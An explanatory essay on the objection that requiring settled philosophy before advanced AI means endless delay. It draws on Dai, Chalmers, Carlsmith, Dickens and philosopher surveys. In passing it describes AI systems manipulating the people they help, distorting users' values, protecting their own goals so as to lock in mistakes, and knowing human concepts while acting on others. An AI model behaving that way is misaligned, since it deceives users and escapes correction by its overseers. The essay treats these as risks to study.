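# The objection that requiring solved philosophy before advanced AI would mean indefinite delay

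## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

The delay objection is an argument against the philosophical standard, the demand that humanity settle certain philosophical questions, or settle them well enough, before anyone builds advanced AI. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and so can change the course of civilisation. Philosophers have argued over some of these questions for centuries without reaching agreement. Critics therefore hold that nobody can ever meet the standard, and that it amounts to permanent postponement, which they believe would do far too much harm.

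Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two web forums where researchers and amateurs discuss the risks of AI. It starts from a distinction between two problems. The first, intent alignment, is getting an AI to do what its operator intends. The second, sometimes called moral alignment, is working out what the operator ought to want, which is a question for moral philosophy. An AI could be perfectly obedient and still bring about a terrible future because the people in charge of it were wrong about ethics or about which beings can suffer.

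### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, set out the worry behind the standard in a few paragraphs. Wei Dai is a computer engineer with a long record in cryptography and in AI safety, and he posted the piece on LessWrong on 10 February 2019, during a discussion of the various reasons for taking AI safety seriously. His premise is that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He then asks how AI could go well in this respect, supposing that everything else about it goes well. At first he could think of three ways, and other people later suggested two more:

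1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. Once they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, they program that understanding into the AI, which solves the remaining problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to solve the problems.
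4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before it colonises space, and spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection", working out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps.
5. Developers make AIs corrigible, so that the AIs accept correction and control by their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have answers. This ends well only if enough users care and if ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

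Dai doubts all five routes for the same general reason, which is that human safety problems, competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordination make it hard to follow any of them without something going wrong. Human safety problems are the ways in which people's own values and judgement can break down, for instance under the influence of a persuasive AI. He concludes that AI developers have a smaller target to hit than they might otherwise think, but he does not call for a halt in the post.

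More specific difficulties came up in the comments, mostly in an exchange between Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was preparing a newsletter item on the post. Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He expected that if engineers solved alignment, enough of the people overseeing AI systems would care about the philosophical questions to get them answered. Dai replied that competition would push AI providers to give users whatever they asked for, whether or not those requests were careful. If the AIs answered to the companies instead, the companies would hold tremendous power, and that power would corrupt them. A corrigible AI in a fast-moving world would also have to ask its overseer many questions, some of which might distort the overseer's values.

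Shah asked why the overseer and the AI could not work on metaphilosophy together, since a capable assistant should only make the work easier. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI will probably give little help with it, and will meanwhile speed up technology a great deal. He thought the obvious machine-learning methods for training an AI to imitate human philosophers were riskier than leaving the work to humans, and nobody had proposed a better method. He also expected developers to neglect philosophical skill if customers paid more for technical skill. Shah was not convinced that the gap between technology and philosophy would widen. He suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophical progress, so AI might have more room to improve on them there, though he called this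 intuition extremely fragile and probably wrong. The debate continues in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, where Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviews Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Which questions, and why a mistake might last

One of the questions is what has moral status, meaning whose interests count for their own sake. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai observes that treating AI systems properly may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. A civilisation could create and mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds because it wrongly thought they were unfeeling, or it could sacrifice people's welfare for machines that feel nothing.

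Another open question is how to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers disagree about whether a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one whose members flourish. Few present-day decisions depend on the answer, but a decision about how to settle other star systems would. An AI that planned the settlement would act on some answer even if nobody had stated one.

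Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, is a third example. Its rival theories recommend different choices when one agent can predict another. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the players are exact copies, one leading theory recommends betrayal, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Its rivals recommend cooperation, because the copies will choose alike. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could often face this situation. Dai recalls that the early AI safety field, under the influence of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, treated decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem and thought it could leave questions of value for later. He considers that ranking a mistake that persists.

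Telling an AI to pursue whatever people would value on reflection, after they had learned more and thought longer, may not avoid all this, because there is no agreed account of what counts as proper reflection. The same person might end up with different values depending on which arguments they heard first, or who made them. To carry out the instruction, an AI would need to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and Dai thinks this may require a solution to metaphilosophy.

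People have acted on wrong answers to moral questions throughout history, and have sometimes reversed the mistake because those who lost out could still argue, organise, vote or fight. Advanced AI could remove that possibility. A group that controlled a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) might be able to impose its values on everyone else indefinitely. An AI that protected its own goals might do the same with no group behind it. The result is called lock-in, a state in which nobody can change values or power arrangements any longer, so mistakes in them become permanent. Lock-in could also happen without a seizure of power. Dai expects that if AI systems slowly distorted their users' values before designers switched to a system meant to reason as idealised humans would, the distortions would probably remain.

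### From a worry to a prohibition

The strictest version of the philosophical standard calls for an immediate and binding global moratorium on building very powerful AI, to last until humanity has solved moral philosophy. Only then would people consider whether to build such a system, and how. The argument is that nobody knows what goals humanity ought to have. This ignorance does limited harm while technology is weak, because the effects of a moral mistake stay small and other people can push back. The room for error shrinks as technology grows stronger, and a slight moral mistake in a superintelligence's goal could lead to an atrocity. Making the AI obey its operator would not prevent this, because people want incompatible things and the AI would make the operator's wishes prevail. So nobody should at present give a very powerful AI any goal, and therefore nobody should build one.

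Requiring solved philosophy before advanced AI goes well beyond Dai's 2019 post. The requirement also leaves undefined when philosophy would count as solved. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) raises the same difficulty about AI pauses in general, asking when a pause should end and what purpose it should serve.

In 2019, a commenter called William_S had raised a related point. He suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, but very hard or impossible to solve them completely enough for the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance that humanity would be lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to minimise existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. William_S accepted that philosophy deserved more effort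 because so much value was at stake, but not that humanity was doomed without a lot of progress.

Another commenter, Shmi, compared AI alignment to quantum electrodynamics. Soviet physicists rejected that theory and related ones for years because of a mathematical defect called the Landau pole. Quantum electrodynamics later became the most precise theory in physics, though by Shmi's account it is still mathematically inconsistent. He suspected that alignment could likewise make adequate progress while deep problems remained open.

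### The objection step by step

Against the strict version, the delay objection runs as follows:

1. Nobody should build advanced AI until humanity has settled the philosophical questions on which a good future depends.
2. Humanity will never settle those questions.
3. So nobody should ever build advanced AI.
4. Never building advanced AI has unacceptable costs.
5. So we should reject (1).

The argument is a reductio. The critic assumes the philosophical standard, derives a consequence, and rejects the standard because the consequence is intolerable. Step (3) follows from (1) and (2). The critic has to supply two different kinds of claim, one in (2) about whether the standard can be met and one in (4) about how bad the delay would be. Either can be false while the other is true.

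On attainability, Dai thought it fairly likely that the philosophical work would need at least a hundred years, and unlikely that it would need billions. If a century or even a millennium were enough, (2) would be false and the standard would lead to a very long but finite delay. A critic could still object to waiting a century, but that objection would need an estimate of the harm and benefit of each year of waiting. The argument above needs neither estimate because it treats the delay as endless. Some participants do think it would be endless. In a thread on Dai's shortform, one commenter claimed that theoretical computer science and AI theory now make philosophical problems tractable. Another replied that the hard problems of ethics have no solutions when framed in any way that preserves the reasons people care about them.

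The objection also works only if "settled" means the same thing in (1) and (2). If it means complete and final agreement, (2) is easy to believe, but (1) becomes a severe requirement. A lower bar, such as answers good enough to avoid disaster, makes (1) more reasonable, but (2) then needs much more support. Dai has also discussed a different kind of condition, under which a pause would end once people had learned to build aligned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy.

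The claim about the harm of delay can be false even if philosophy never ends. Another commenter in the discussion under Dai's posts favours a ban on human-level AI for at least a very long time, and finds it plausible that it will never be fine to create a non-human AI more capable than humanity. On this view, people should go on increasing their own abilities and keep machines less capable than themselves. Someone who holds this view can accept (3) and deny (4), so the reductio doesn't refute their position.

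Several losses fall under (4). People alive today would go without whatever cures and wealth advanced AI might have brought them, and suffering that it could have ended would continue. Humanity would stay exposed to background risk (also called state risk), the chance per year of catastrophe from causes other than the AI whose launch is in question, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Delaying expansion into space would also mean astronomical waste, the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. These losses have to be weighed against transition risk, the one-off chance that launching advanced AI itself goes catastrophically wrong. (5) follows only if "unacceptable" means worse than launching advanced AI with the philosophical questions still open.

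How much each loss matters depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway counts, so losing the cures and the wealth matters a great deal, while leaving galaxies empty hardly matters. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, so preventing their existence can be a loss. The objection can therefore appeal to people who hold either view, though for different reasons.

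The delay objection often comes with a claim about feasibility. One reader told Dai that no pause long enough to help will ever happen, even if it would be a good idea, and that people will go ahead without a solution to anything. If that is right, a policy of requiring solved philosophy first would have no effect. It does not follow that a long pause would do more harm than good, or that philosophy has no answers.

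In practice critics often state the objection as a worry about how people argue. They fear that advocates of caution will describe a problem so broadly that it has no solution, then cite the lack of a solution as grounds for very costly policies such as an AI pause, without having shown why the problem needs solving. These critics can welcome some research on metaphilosophy, but they want its scope to be far narrower than a perfect foundation for everything. The reply is that such work belongs in a portfolio of efforts, most of them aimed at more tractable problems, as a hedge against the possibility that the whole field's assumptions are wrong. Narrowing the scope too early would weaken the hedge, because researchers would be judging the new work by the assumptions it was supposed to test. A person can give this reply without endorsing (1), since including this work in a portfolio does not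 require anything else to wait for it.

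## Can the philosophical questions ever be settled?

The main evidence that humanity will never settle these questions is philosophy's long record of disagreement. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what people can learn without reaching agreement, and partly on whether better minds than ours could settle the questions.

### What philosophers believe

The best figures come from two surveys that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In November 2009 they put thirty questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and about 47 per cent replied. Most of these departments specialise in analytic philosophy, the tradition of explicit argument that dominates English-speaking universities. PhilPapers counts 3,226 respondents in all, including graduate students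 and other people outside the chosen departments. The second survey, in October and November 2020, put 100 questions to a wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it.

Several questions bear directly on what an advanced AI should do. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and anti-realists deny it. In normative ethics, consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when the results are good, and virtue ethicists start from good character. Physicalists think the mind is wholly physical. Newcomb's problem divides decision theorists in much the same way as the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In it, a chooser can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box,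 but only if it predicted that the chooser would leave the second box behind.

Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those from 100 similar departments in 2020 to see how opinion had changed. The table gives the percentage of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward each view and no other.

| Question | View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 |
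| | Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| | Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| | Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| | Take one box | 21.3 | 20.1 |

Every figure in the table moved by less than four percentage points in eleven years. Among philosophers who answered both times, most views gained or lost less than two points of relative support, though consequentialism lost about four and virtue ethics gained about four.

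Opinion about consciousness is even more scattered. In the wider 2020 group, 33 per cent favoured functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the roles they play, 22 per cent favoured dualism, and the rest were spread over several other theories. While 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, 27 per cent rejected this. Only 3 per cent thought any AI system of 2020 was conscious.

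Deferring to experts would not obviously help. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other respondents, but the survey data cannot show whether studying the subject produces belief or believers choose to study it. The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the trolley problem, philosophers were asked whether they would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, either before or after considering whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The share who would turn the trolley was 89 per cent in one order and 78 per cent in the other.

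These figures are limited because most respondents came from a single tradition, and more than three-quarters of the people invited in 2020 did not finish. Eleven years is also a very short time in the history of philosophy. The surveys show that philosophers disagree now and change their minds slowly, but they do not show that the questions can never be settled.

### Convergence as a measure of progress

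In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it makes less than the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology). He measures progress by collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body or what the fundamental principles of morality are.

The procedure is to list the questions that people in a field thought were big at the start of some period, measure how far they agreed on each answer then, and measure it again at the end. The list has to come from the past because disagreement is part of what makes a present-day question big. For the degree of agreement Chalmers suggests a variant of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

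α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between pairs of respondents, and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

A proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, which nobody has, so Chalmers offers partial evidence. In the 2009 survey, the view that the external world exists and we can know about it was the only one, across thirty questions, with more than 80 per cent support. The leading view had less than 60 per cent on 23 questions. He also compares progress on two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 open problems in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

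Chalmers's explanation begins with the way philosophers argue. Mathematical proofs start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and experiments start from observations that others can repeat, but a philosophical argument for a surprising conclusion nearly always contains a premise that opponents can reject without much embarrassment. They choose which premise to reject and accept the consequences. More careful versions of a theory replace crude ones, so argument produces what he calls sophisticated disagreement. Philosophers do better at showing that a specific theory is false. For example, almost all of them now accept that knowledge is more than justified true belief, because Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone's justified belief is true by luck.

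A popular defence of philosophy is that its successes become separate fields. Physics, psychology, logic and linguistics all grew out of philosophy once people found reliable methods for their questions, leaving philosophy with the questions nobody yet knows how to answer. Chalmers accepts part of this, but points out that psychology did not settle the mind–body problem when it left philosophy, and that the defence does not explain why the remaining questions have resisted solution for so long.

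Other writers dispute the use of convergence to measure progress. *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) argues that there is no objective way to compare the progress of whole fields, Chalmers's convergence included, and that we should stay agnostic. Helton (2024) rejects the assumption that ideal progress would involve convergence, and argues that substantial agreement would conflict with philosophy's aims. That may be a good account of an academic discipline, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide which values to build into a machine, since the machine will act on some view whether or not philosophers benefit from holding many.

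### Dietrich's pessimism and Stoljar's optimism

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, takes a much bleaker view in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011). He thinks that philosophy has made no progress in some three thousand years and has changed only to stay current. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern campus, where the physics and biology lectures shock him so much that he faints, but in the metaphysics and ethics classes he understands the professors and starts correcting them.

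The obvious objection is that we now know slavery is wrong. Dietrich agrees that society has improved, but does not credit philosophers. He says activists and political leaders changed people's minds about slavery, and philosophers had to catch up, apart from a few writers such as John Locke and John Stuart Mill. He adds that philosophers still cannot agree on why slavery is wrong, which he thinks was their job to explain.

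Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defends what he calls a reasonable optimism. According to *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a critical reply to him, he claims that there is progress "on all or reasonably many of the big questions". His case relies on distinguishing topics from questions. The topic of how mind and body are related may last for ever, but the questions people ask about it change, and philosophers may answer one question before another takes its place. Aristotle could then recognise the topic of a modern lecture even if the students had answers to questions he never solved. The critic replies that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

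Most philosophers are closer to Stoljar's view than to Dietrich's. In a 2020 survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought there had been a lot of philosophical progress, 47 per cent a little and 4 per cent none. Dietrich explains this by comparing his colleagues to patients who cannot recognise their own disability. This makes his position hard to test, because he can treat any philosopher's disagreement as another symptom. His better evidence is that philosophy lacks theories that nearly everyone accepts as true, which Chalmers had already granted. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) likewise complains that professional philosophers keep publishing more without converging on the big questions.

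### Consensus, knowledge and improvement

People who say that philosophy makes no progress may mean that philosophers do not agree, that nobody knows the answers, or that understanding does not improve. The surveys support only the first claim, which does not imply the other two.

Chalmers thinks a good argument can sometimes give a person knowledge even when her peers reject it. He is much more doubtful about collective knowledge. When the experts on a question are seriously divided, the community does not know the answer, even if a few of its members do. Collective knowledge matters most for the delay objection. Even if one philosopher has worked out the correct theory of moral status, a government that must decide how to treat digital minds has no way to tell her apart from dozens of equally confident philosophers who defend incompatible theories.

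Philosophers often make progress without reaching agreement. They have ruled out many theories, learned how different claims depend on one another and described new positions. Chalmers quotes with approval the view of Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, though mostly about smaller questions. The record strongly supports the claim that humanity will never settle philosophical questions in the sense of reaching full agreement. It is much weaker evidence about whether we can find answers good enough to avoid disaster, because nobody has surveyed philosophers on which answers would be disastrous. In his interview with Forethought, Dai also discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to converge at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

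Dai and Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, both think that moral understanding has improved over roughly the last three thousand years. If they are right, people have made progress on even the hardest of these questions, and a patient civilisation might expect to make more. But behaviour may have improved without any gain in understanding. Forced labour became less profitable as machines replaced muscle. Greater wealth made it easier for societies to be gentler, and courts and trade gave people selfish reasons to treat strangers decently. On this account, people would return to older habits if the incentives changed.

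Dietrich's point about activists does little to weaken the optimistic view, since the philosophical standard concerns whether humanity can find answers, not which profession finds them. The point about incentives is more serious, because convenience shapes opinions as well as conduct. Technology and wealth may therefore help explain why people came to think a practice wrong, as well as why they stopped it. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be reforms that people accepted against their own interests, but even those would show only that humanity can recognise certain wrongs after a long time. AI may raise cases with no close precedent. To decide whether it is wrong to copy, pause or delete a digital mind, people may need to know why slavery is wrong as well as that it is.

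### The circularity charge

Colin McGinn holds that philosophical problems have solutions that human minds are not built to find, much as a dog cannot learn English. Peter van Inwagen argues that because minds could have almost any level of ability, it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were just above the level that philosophy requires. Given how little progress there has been, he thinks we are probably below it. Chalmers is unconvinced and considers the question open, since humans seem to be just above the level that science and mathematics require, and that level might be enough for philosophy too. He adds that if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, people might still get answers by enhancing their own intelligence, or by building machines that build still more intelligent machines.

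This leads to the charge that the philosophical standard is circular. If people could settle the questions given enough time, the delay would end, though perhaps after centuries. But if the questions are too hard for humans, waiting would achieve nothing unless better minds appeared. The most obvious way to get better minds is to build advanced AI, which the standard forbids until someone has answered the questions. Defending the standard by stressing how hard philosophy is therefore strengthens the case that humans cannot meet it alone.

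The charge fails against some versions of the standard. Better minds might come from genetic or medical enhancement of people, or from uploads, which are detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes a colleague who expects the first aligned AI to develop uploading quickly and then leave philosophy to the uploads. This plan still needs a very capable AI at the start, but not one that is good at philosophy. The charge also fails if no mind can solve the problems. Thomas Nagel traces them to a permanent clash between the subjective and the objective point of view, and Dietrich takes this to mean that any conscious being of human intelligence would run into them. In that case, AI would not make the standard achievable, but no policy would produce the answers either.

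It is hard to judge whether humans can do the work because so few have tried. Philosophers have spent centuries on ethics, but Dai found virtually nobody else working on metaphilosophy or on making AIs philosophically competent. Besides the colleague who relied on uploads, he describes one who had an unpublished idea and was too busy to write it up, one who kept the subject in the back of their mind, and one who thought it important but was better suited to other work. A commenter who was building a company explained the neglect differently, arguing that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so they learn more philosophy from running institutions and engineering projects than from thinking about metaphilosophy in isolation. The commenter also doubted that there is any single right way to do philosophy. Dai asked which philosophical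 questions building a company was supposed to clear up. The answer was mostly about practical decisions and the commenter's own values, so it offers little help with consciousness or decision theory.

### Could AI do the philosophy?

The circularity charge assumes that advanced AI could answer questions that humans cannot. Matthew Adelstein wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could, at least in principle, make AIs able to find the truth about major moral questions. Even if AIs did not reach the truth, he thinks they would probably get closer to it than humans.

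His first reason is that philosophy needs almost no physical experiments, so a large population of fast AIs could make progress without waiting for lab results. He also points out that humans seem to have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Engineers who deliberately trained AIs for philosophical skill might do better than evolution did. A world with superintelligence would also have an enormous supply of intellectual labour for inventing better training methods. He puts current models somewhere above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in philosophy.

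The analogy with evolution is weakened by its assumption that humans already have knowledge of the disputed kind. Adelstein's example is his claim to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that puzzle, a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Adelstein says one-third. In 2020, 28 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question agreed with him, 19 per cent said one-half, and the rest gave some other answer.

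In one of Adelstein's two training plans, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and engineers train the AIs to do better. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works if judges can recognise philosophy somewhat better than they could produce, as many readers can recognise the quality of Derek Parfit's work without being able to match it. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who interviewed Adelstein, doubts that AIs can evaluate their successors as reliably as the plan requires. Small errors of taste could grow with each generation, and the philosophers who graded the first AIs would not be able to see them.

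The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the consequences of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple theories. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. Adelstein admits that the rules that work in physics might fail in ethics, where success may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A more immediate problem, given the circularity charge, is that Shulman's plan starts with several superintelligences. It might help people who have already built them, but someone who wants the answers first cannot use it.

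Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that an AI learns from a limited range of cases and must then apply concepts such as honesty to cases unlike any it has met. Philosophers do something similar when they test a definition against strange examples and revise either the definition or their judgment about the example, whichever seems less secure. Since there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, Carlsmith wants AIs to extend them as humans would on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be capable of this, and he worries mainly about whether they will be disposed to do it. An AI might know how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new case and still act on a different idea.

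Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, moral status and decision theory. He denies that people must have the answers now, or even know what procedure would produce them. Many philosophical mistakes do little harm, and a mistake threatens the whole future only if it leads civilisation permanently down the wrong path. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, which requires little philosophy, since people can see that killing everyone is bad without a theory of ethics. Those AIs could then help with the harder questions. He makes an exception for the philosophical question of how persuasion differs from manipulation. People would have to get that roughly right at the start, because any AI clever enough to help with philosophy could also manipulate the people it was helping.

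### Why AI might be good at everything else first

Mathematics shows what AI can do when its answers can be checked. In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in the field. How a model finds a proof matters little, because mathematicians can go through it step by step and software can check a formal version. Checking also helps with training, because developers can reward millions of correct proofs without having a human read them.

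Dai thinks philosophy lacks both this kind of check and an explicit account of how to do it well. Mathematicians can write down the axioms and rules they use. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts new data by considering every computer program that could have produced the old data and giving more weight to the shorter ones. It is useless in practice, but it describes ideal learning from evidence fairly precisely. Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy, and he would be surprised if the training methods that work for science worked equally well for philosophy, which people understand much less.

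Williamson would expect the gap to be smaller. He holds that philosophy is a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from each other. Like philosophers, mathematicians do few experiments, and theoretical physics may have more in common with philosophy than with experimental physics. If he is right, skill in science should carry over to philosophy to some extent. But his claim is about the nature of the subject, and what matters for AI is how quickly mistakes come to light. An AI that believed two plus two made five would soon fail at practical tasks, while one that was wrong about which beings can suffer might keep succeeding at everything it tried. Carlsmith grants much of this. He observes that forecasters eventually find out what happened, whereas ethics has no such moment, and even a new consensus might be wrong.

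*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, by Michael Dickens, concerns the threats to the long-run future that would remain even if engineers solved alignment, such as the mistreatment of digital minds and moral error. Dickens argues that AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default AIs will start improving AI before they can do the philosophy. The resulting intelligence explosion, a rapid climb to superintelligence, will arrive while the philosophical questions are still open. AI might well answer them eventually, but only after it had become powerful enough for wrong answers to be catastrophic.

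He also attacks the assumption behind the ladder of graders. He says experts can tell that Immanuel Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but it is not clear that they can tell whether Kant was better than David Hume, and the work ahead calls for better philosophy than either produced. Adelstein's example of Parfit shows only that people can recognise excellence within the human range, where generations of critics have had time to argue over the books. Nobody yet knows how far above that range a judge can recognise excellence, and the case for delegating philosophy to AI depends heavily on this.

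Even a correct theory would help only if it changed what the AI does. Dickens's example is factory farming, which he says continues even though nearly all moral philosophers condemn it. Respondents to the 2020 survey were more divided on the nearest question, with 48 per cent thinking it permissible to eat meat and 45 per cent not, though that question was about eating animals in ordinary circumstances, not about factory farms. Either way, an AI that does whatever its users want could know the right answer and still follow instructions to act wrongly.

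### Using AI and then stopping

One of Dickens's options is a middle position between banning advanced AI and racing to superintelligence. Developers would build AIs of roughly human ability, then build nothing more capable until people had used these assistants to reach well-supported answers to the open philosophical questions. The assistants would have to be aligned well enough and refuse harmful requests. Governments would also have to prepare the halt in advance, because AIs able to do AI research could start an intelligence explosion soon after they appeared. In a riskier version, nobody stops, and people hurry through the philosophy in the time between very useful AI and AI that controls the future. Dickens thinks this version would work only if the problems are much easier than they look.

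The middle position answers the circularity charge by banning only superintelligence until the philosophical questions are settled. AI that does most intellectual work as well as people is already advanced AI, so anyone who adopts this plan has given up the strict standard. The plan is not circular if human-level assistants are enough to settle the questions. They would work fast, in great numbers and without tiring, which might achieve a lot if philosophy has been short of labour. But if the questions are beyond human-level minds altogether, as McGinn and van Inwagen suspect, a million such minds may still fail. The plan would then be circular again, because settling the questions would take the superintelligence that it bans until they are settled.

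Dickens leans toward halting frontier development now, though he has doubts about whether governments could achieve it and whether it would help. He worries that most humans take little interest in the welfare of wild animals or digital minds, so they might not use the extra time to think about either. An aligned superintelligence might do better, even if nobody had told it to work on these problems. He favors a pause mainly because he has less confidence in the alternatives.

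A critic of Dai's position questions whether anyone needs the general answers that philosophers look for. On this view, many philosophical problems have no satisfying solution that holds in every conceivable case, but people can often make them solvable by asking only about the actual world. The critic's example is induction, the problem of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result, shows that no learning method beats every other across all possible worlds. Engineers still build systems that learn very well, because our world has regularities and their methods only have to work here. Perhaps AI developers could likewise manage with rules for the moral and strategic problems that will actually come up.

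This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on complete solutions, and quantum electrodynamics is a precedent for it, but it works less well for values. With induction, engineers can see which methods succeed, so they can do without a proof. They have no comparable way to tell whether a working rule about digital minds is a good approximation or a terrible mistake. It is also hard to know in advance which problems will come up. Dai imagines an otherwise aligned AI when events are moving too fast for its user to follow. The AI has to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, whether to alter itself and how to treat other AIs. Its user may be a poor philosopher, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would think after years of reflection. Answers fitted to our world would have to be ready before anyone had seen how the first such decisions turned out.

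## Do advocates of caution ask for settled philosophy?

The difficulty of philosophy is an objection to advocates of caution only if they want everyone to wait until it is solved. The proposed moratorium until humanity has solved moral philosophy would require this. The better-known proposals set different conditions, and some don't mention philosophy.

Critics often call such delays "indefinite", which can mean either that nobody has set an end date or that the delay will never end. If a city closes a bridge until engineers have repaired it, nobody may know whether the work will take a month or a year, but everyone knows what will reopen the bridge. The closure would never end if the city instead required engineers to guarantee that the bridge would never fail. The delay objection depends on the second meaning, since its third step is that nobody should ever build advanced AI. To establish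 that step, a critic has to show that nothing could satisfy the condition for going ahead, or that people could never tell when they had satisfied it, and the lack of an end date shows neither.

Full resolution of philosophical questions is the strictest condition anyone has proposed, and the record of philosophical disagreement counts against it more than against any other. If it also requires everyone to agree, a few stubborn dissenters could delay advanced AI forever.

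### Dai's Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted in July 2026, Dai shifts his focus from the answers to philosophical questions to people's abilities. He thinks humans are currently too flawed to build powerful AIs, to oversee them, or to serve as the model for an AI's values. He lists eight flaws. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They care a great deal about power and status, which one person can usually gain only at another's expense. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. He avoids the phrase "long reflection" because it suggests that people only need more time to think.

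Asking for competence is less demanding than asking for finished answers, much as a doctor can be competent without knowing a cure for every disease. But some of the flaws Dai lists look like philosophical problems themselves. The first is that humanity has no workable moral framework, because consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems. Another is that people do not understand what philosophy is, and fixing that would require solving at least part of metaphilosophy.

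His comments under the post suggest the same. One reader observed that people can want something without enjoying it, enjoy it without wanting it, or approve of it afterwards without having done either, and asked whether more reflection would show which of these matters most. Dai thought it plausible, though far from certain, that competent reflection could eventually answer such questions. He wanted to "definitively find out" before humanity made irreversible choices based on what it thinks its values are. This condition is close to the strict philosophical standard if he meant finding out the answers, but it is easier to meet if he meant finding out whether there are any, because a proof that a question has no answer would also satisfy it.

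Dai bases his hope on the moral and philosophical progress that people have somehow made over thousands of years, though he grants that the process "may or may not end up succeeding". He wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and keep anyone from gaining the power to derail it, until humanity can justify reshaping the universe as it wishes. He does not say how much improvement would be enough.

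A commenter asked how anyone would know when humans are safe, suspected that the answer would be "never", and called that a non-starter. Another suggested looking for equations that describe the tension between technology and culture, and testing them against historical events. Under this proposal, humans would be safe once the model showed that the system was stable or oscillating, and no longer chaotic. If no such model could be found, people could not know in any absolute sense whether they were safe.

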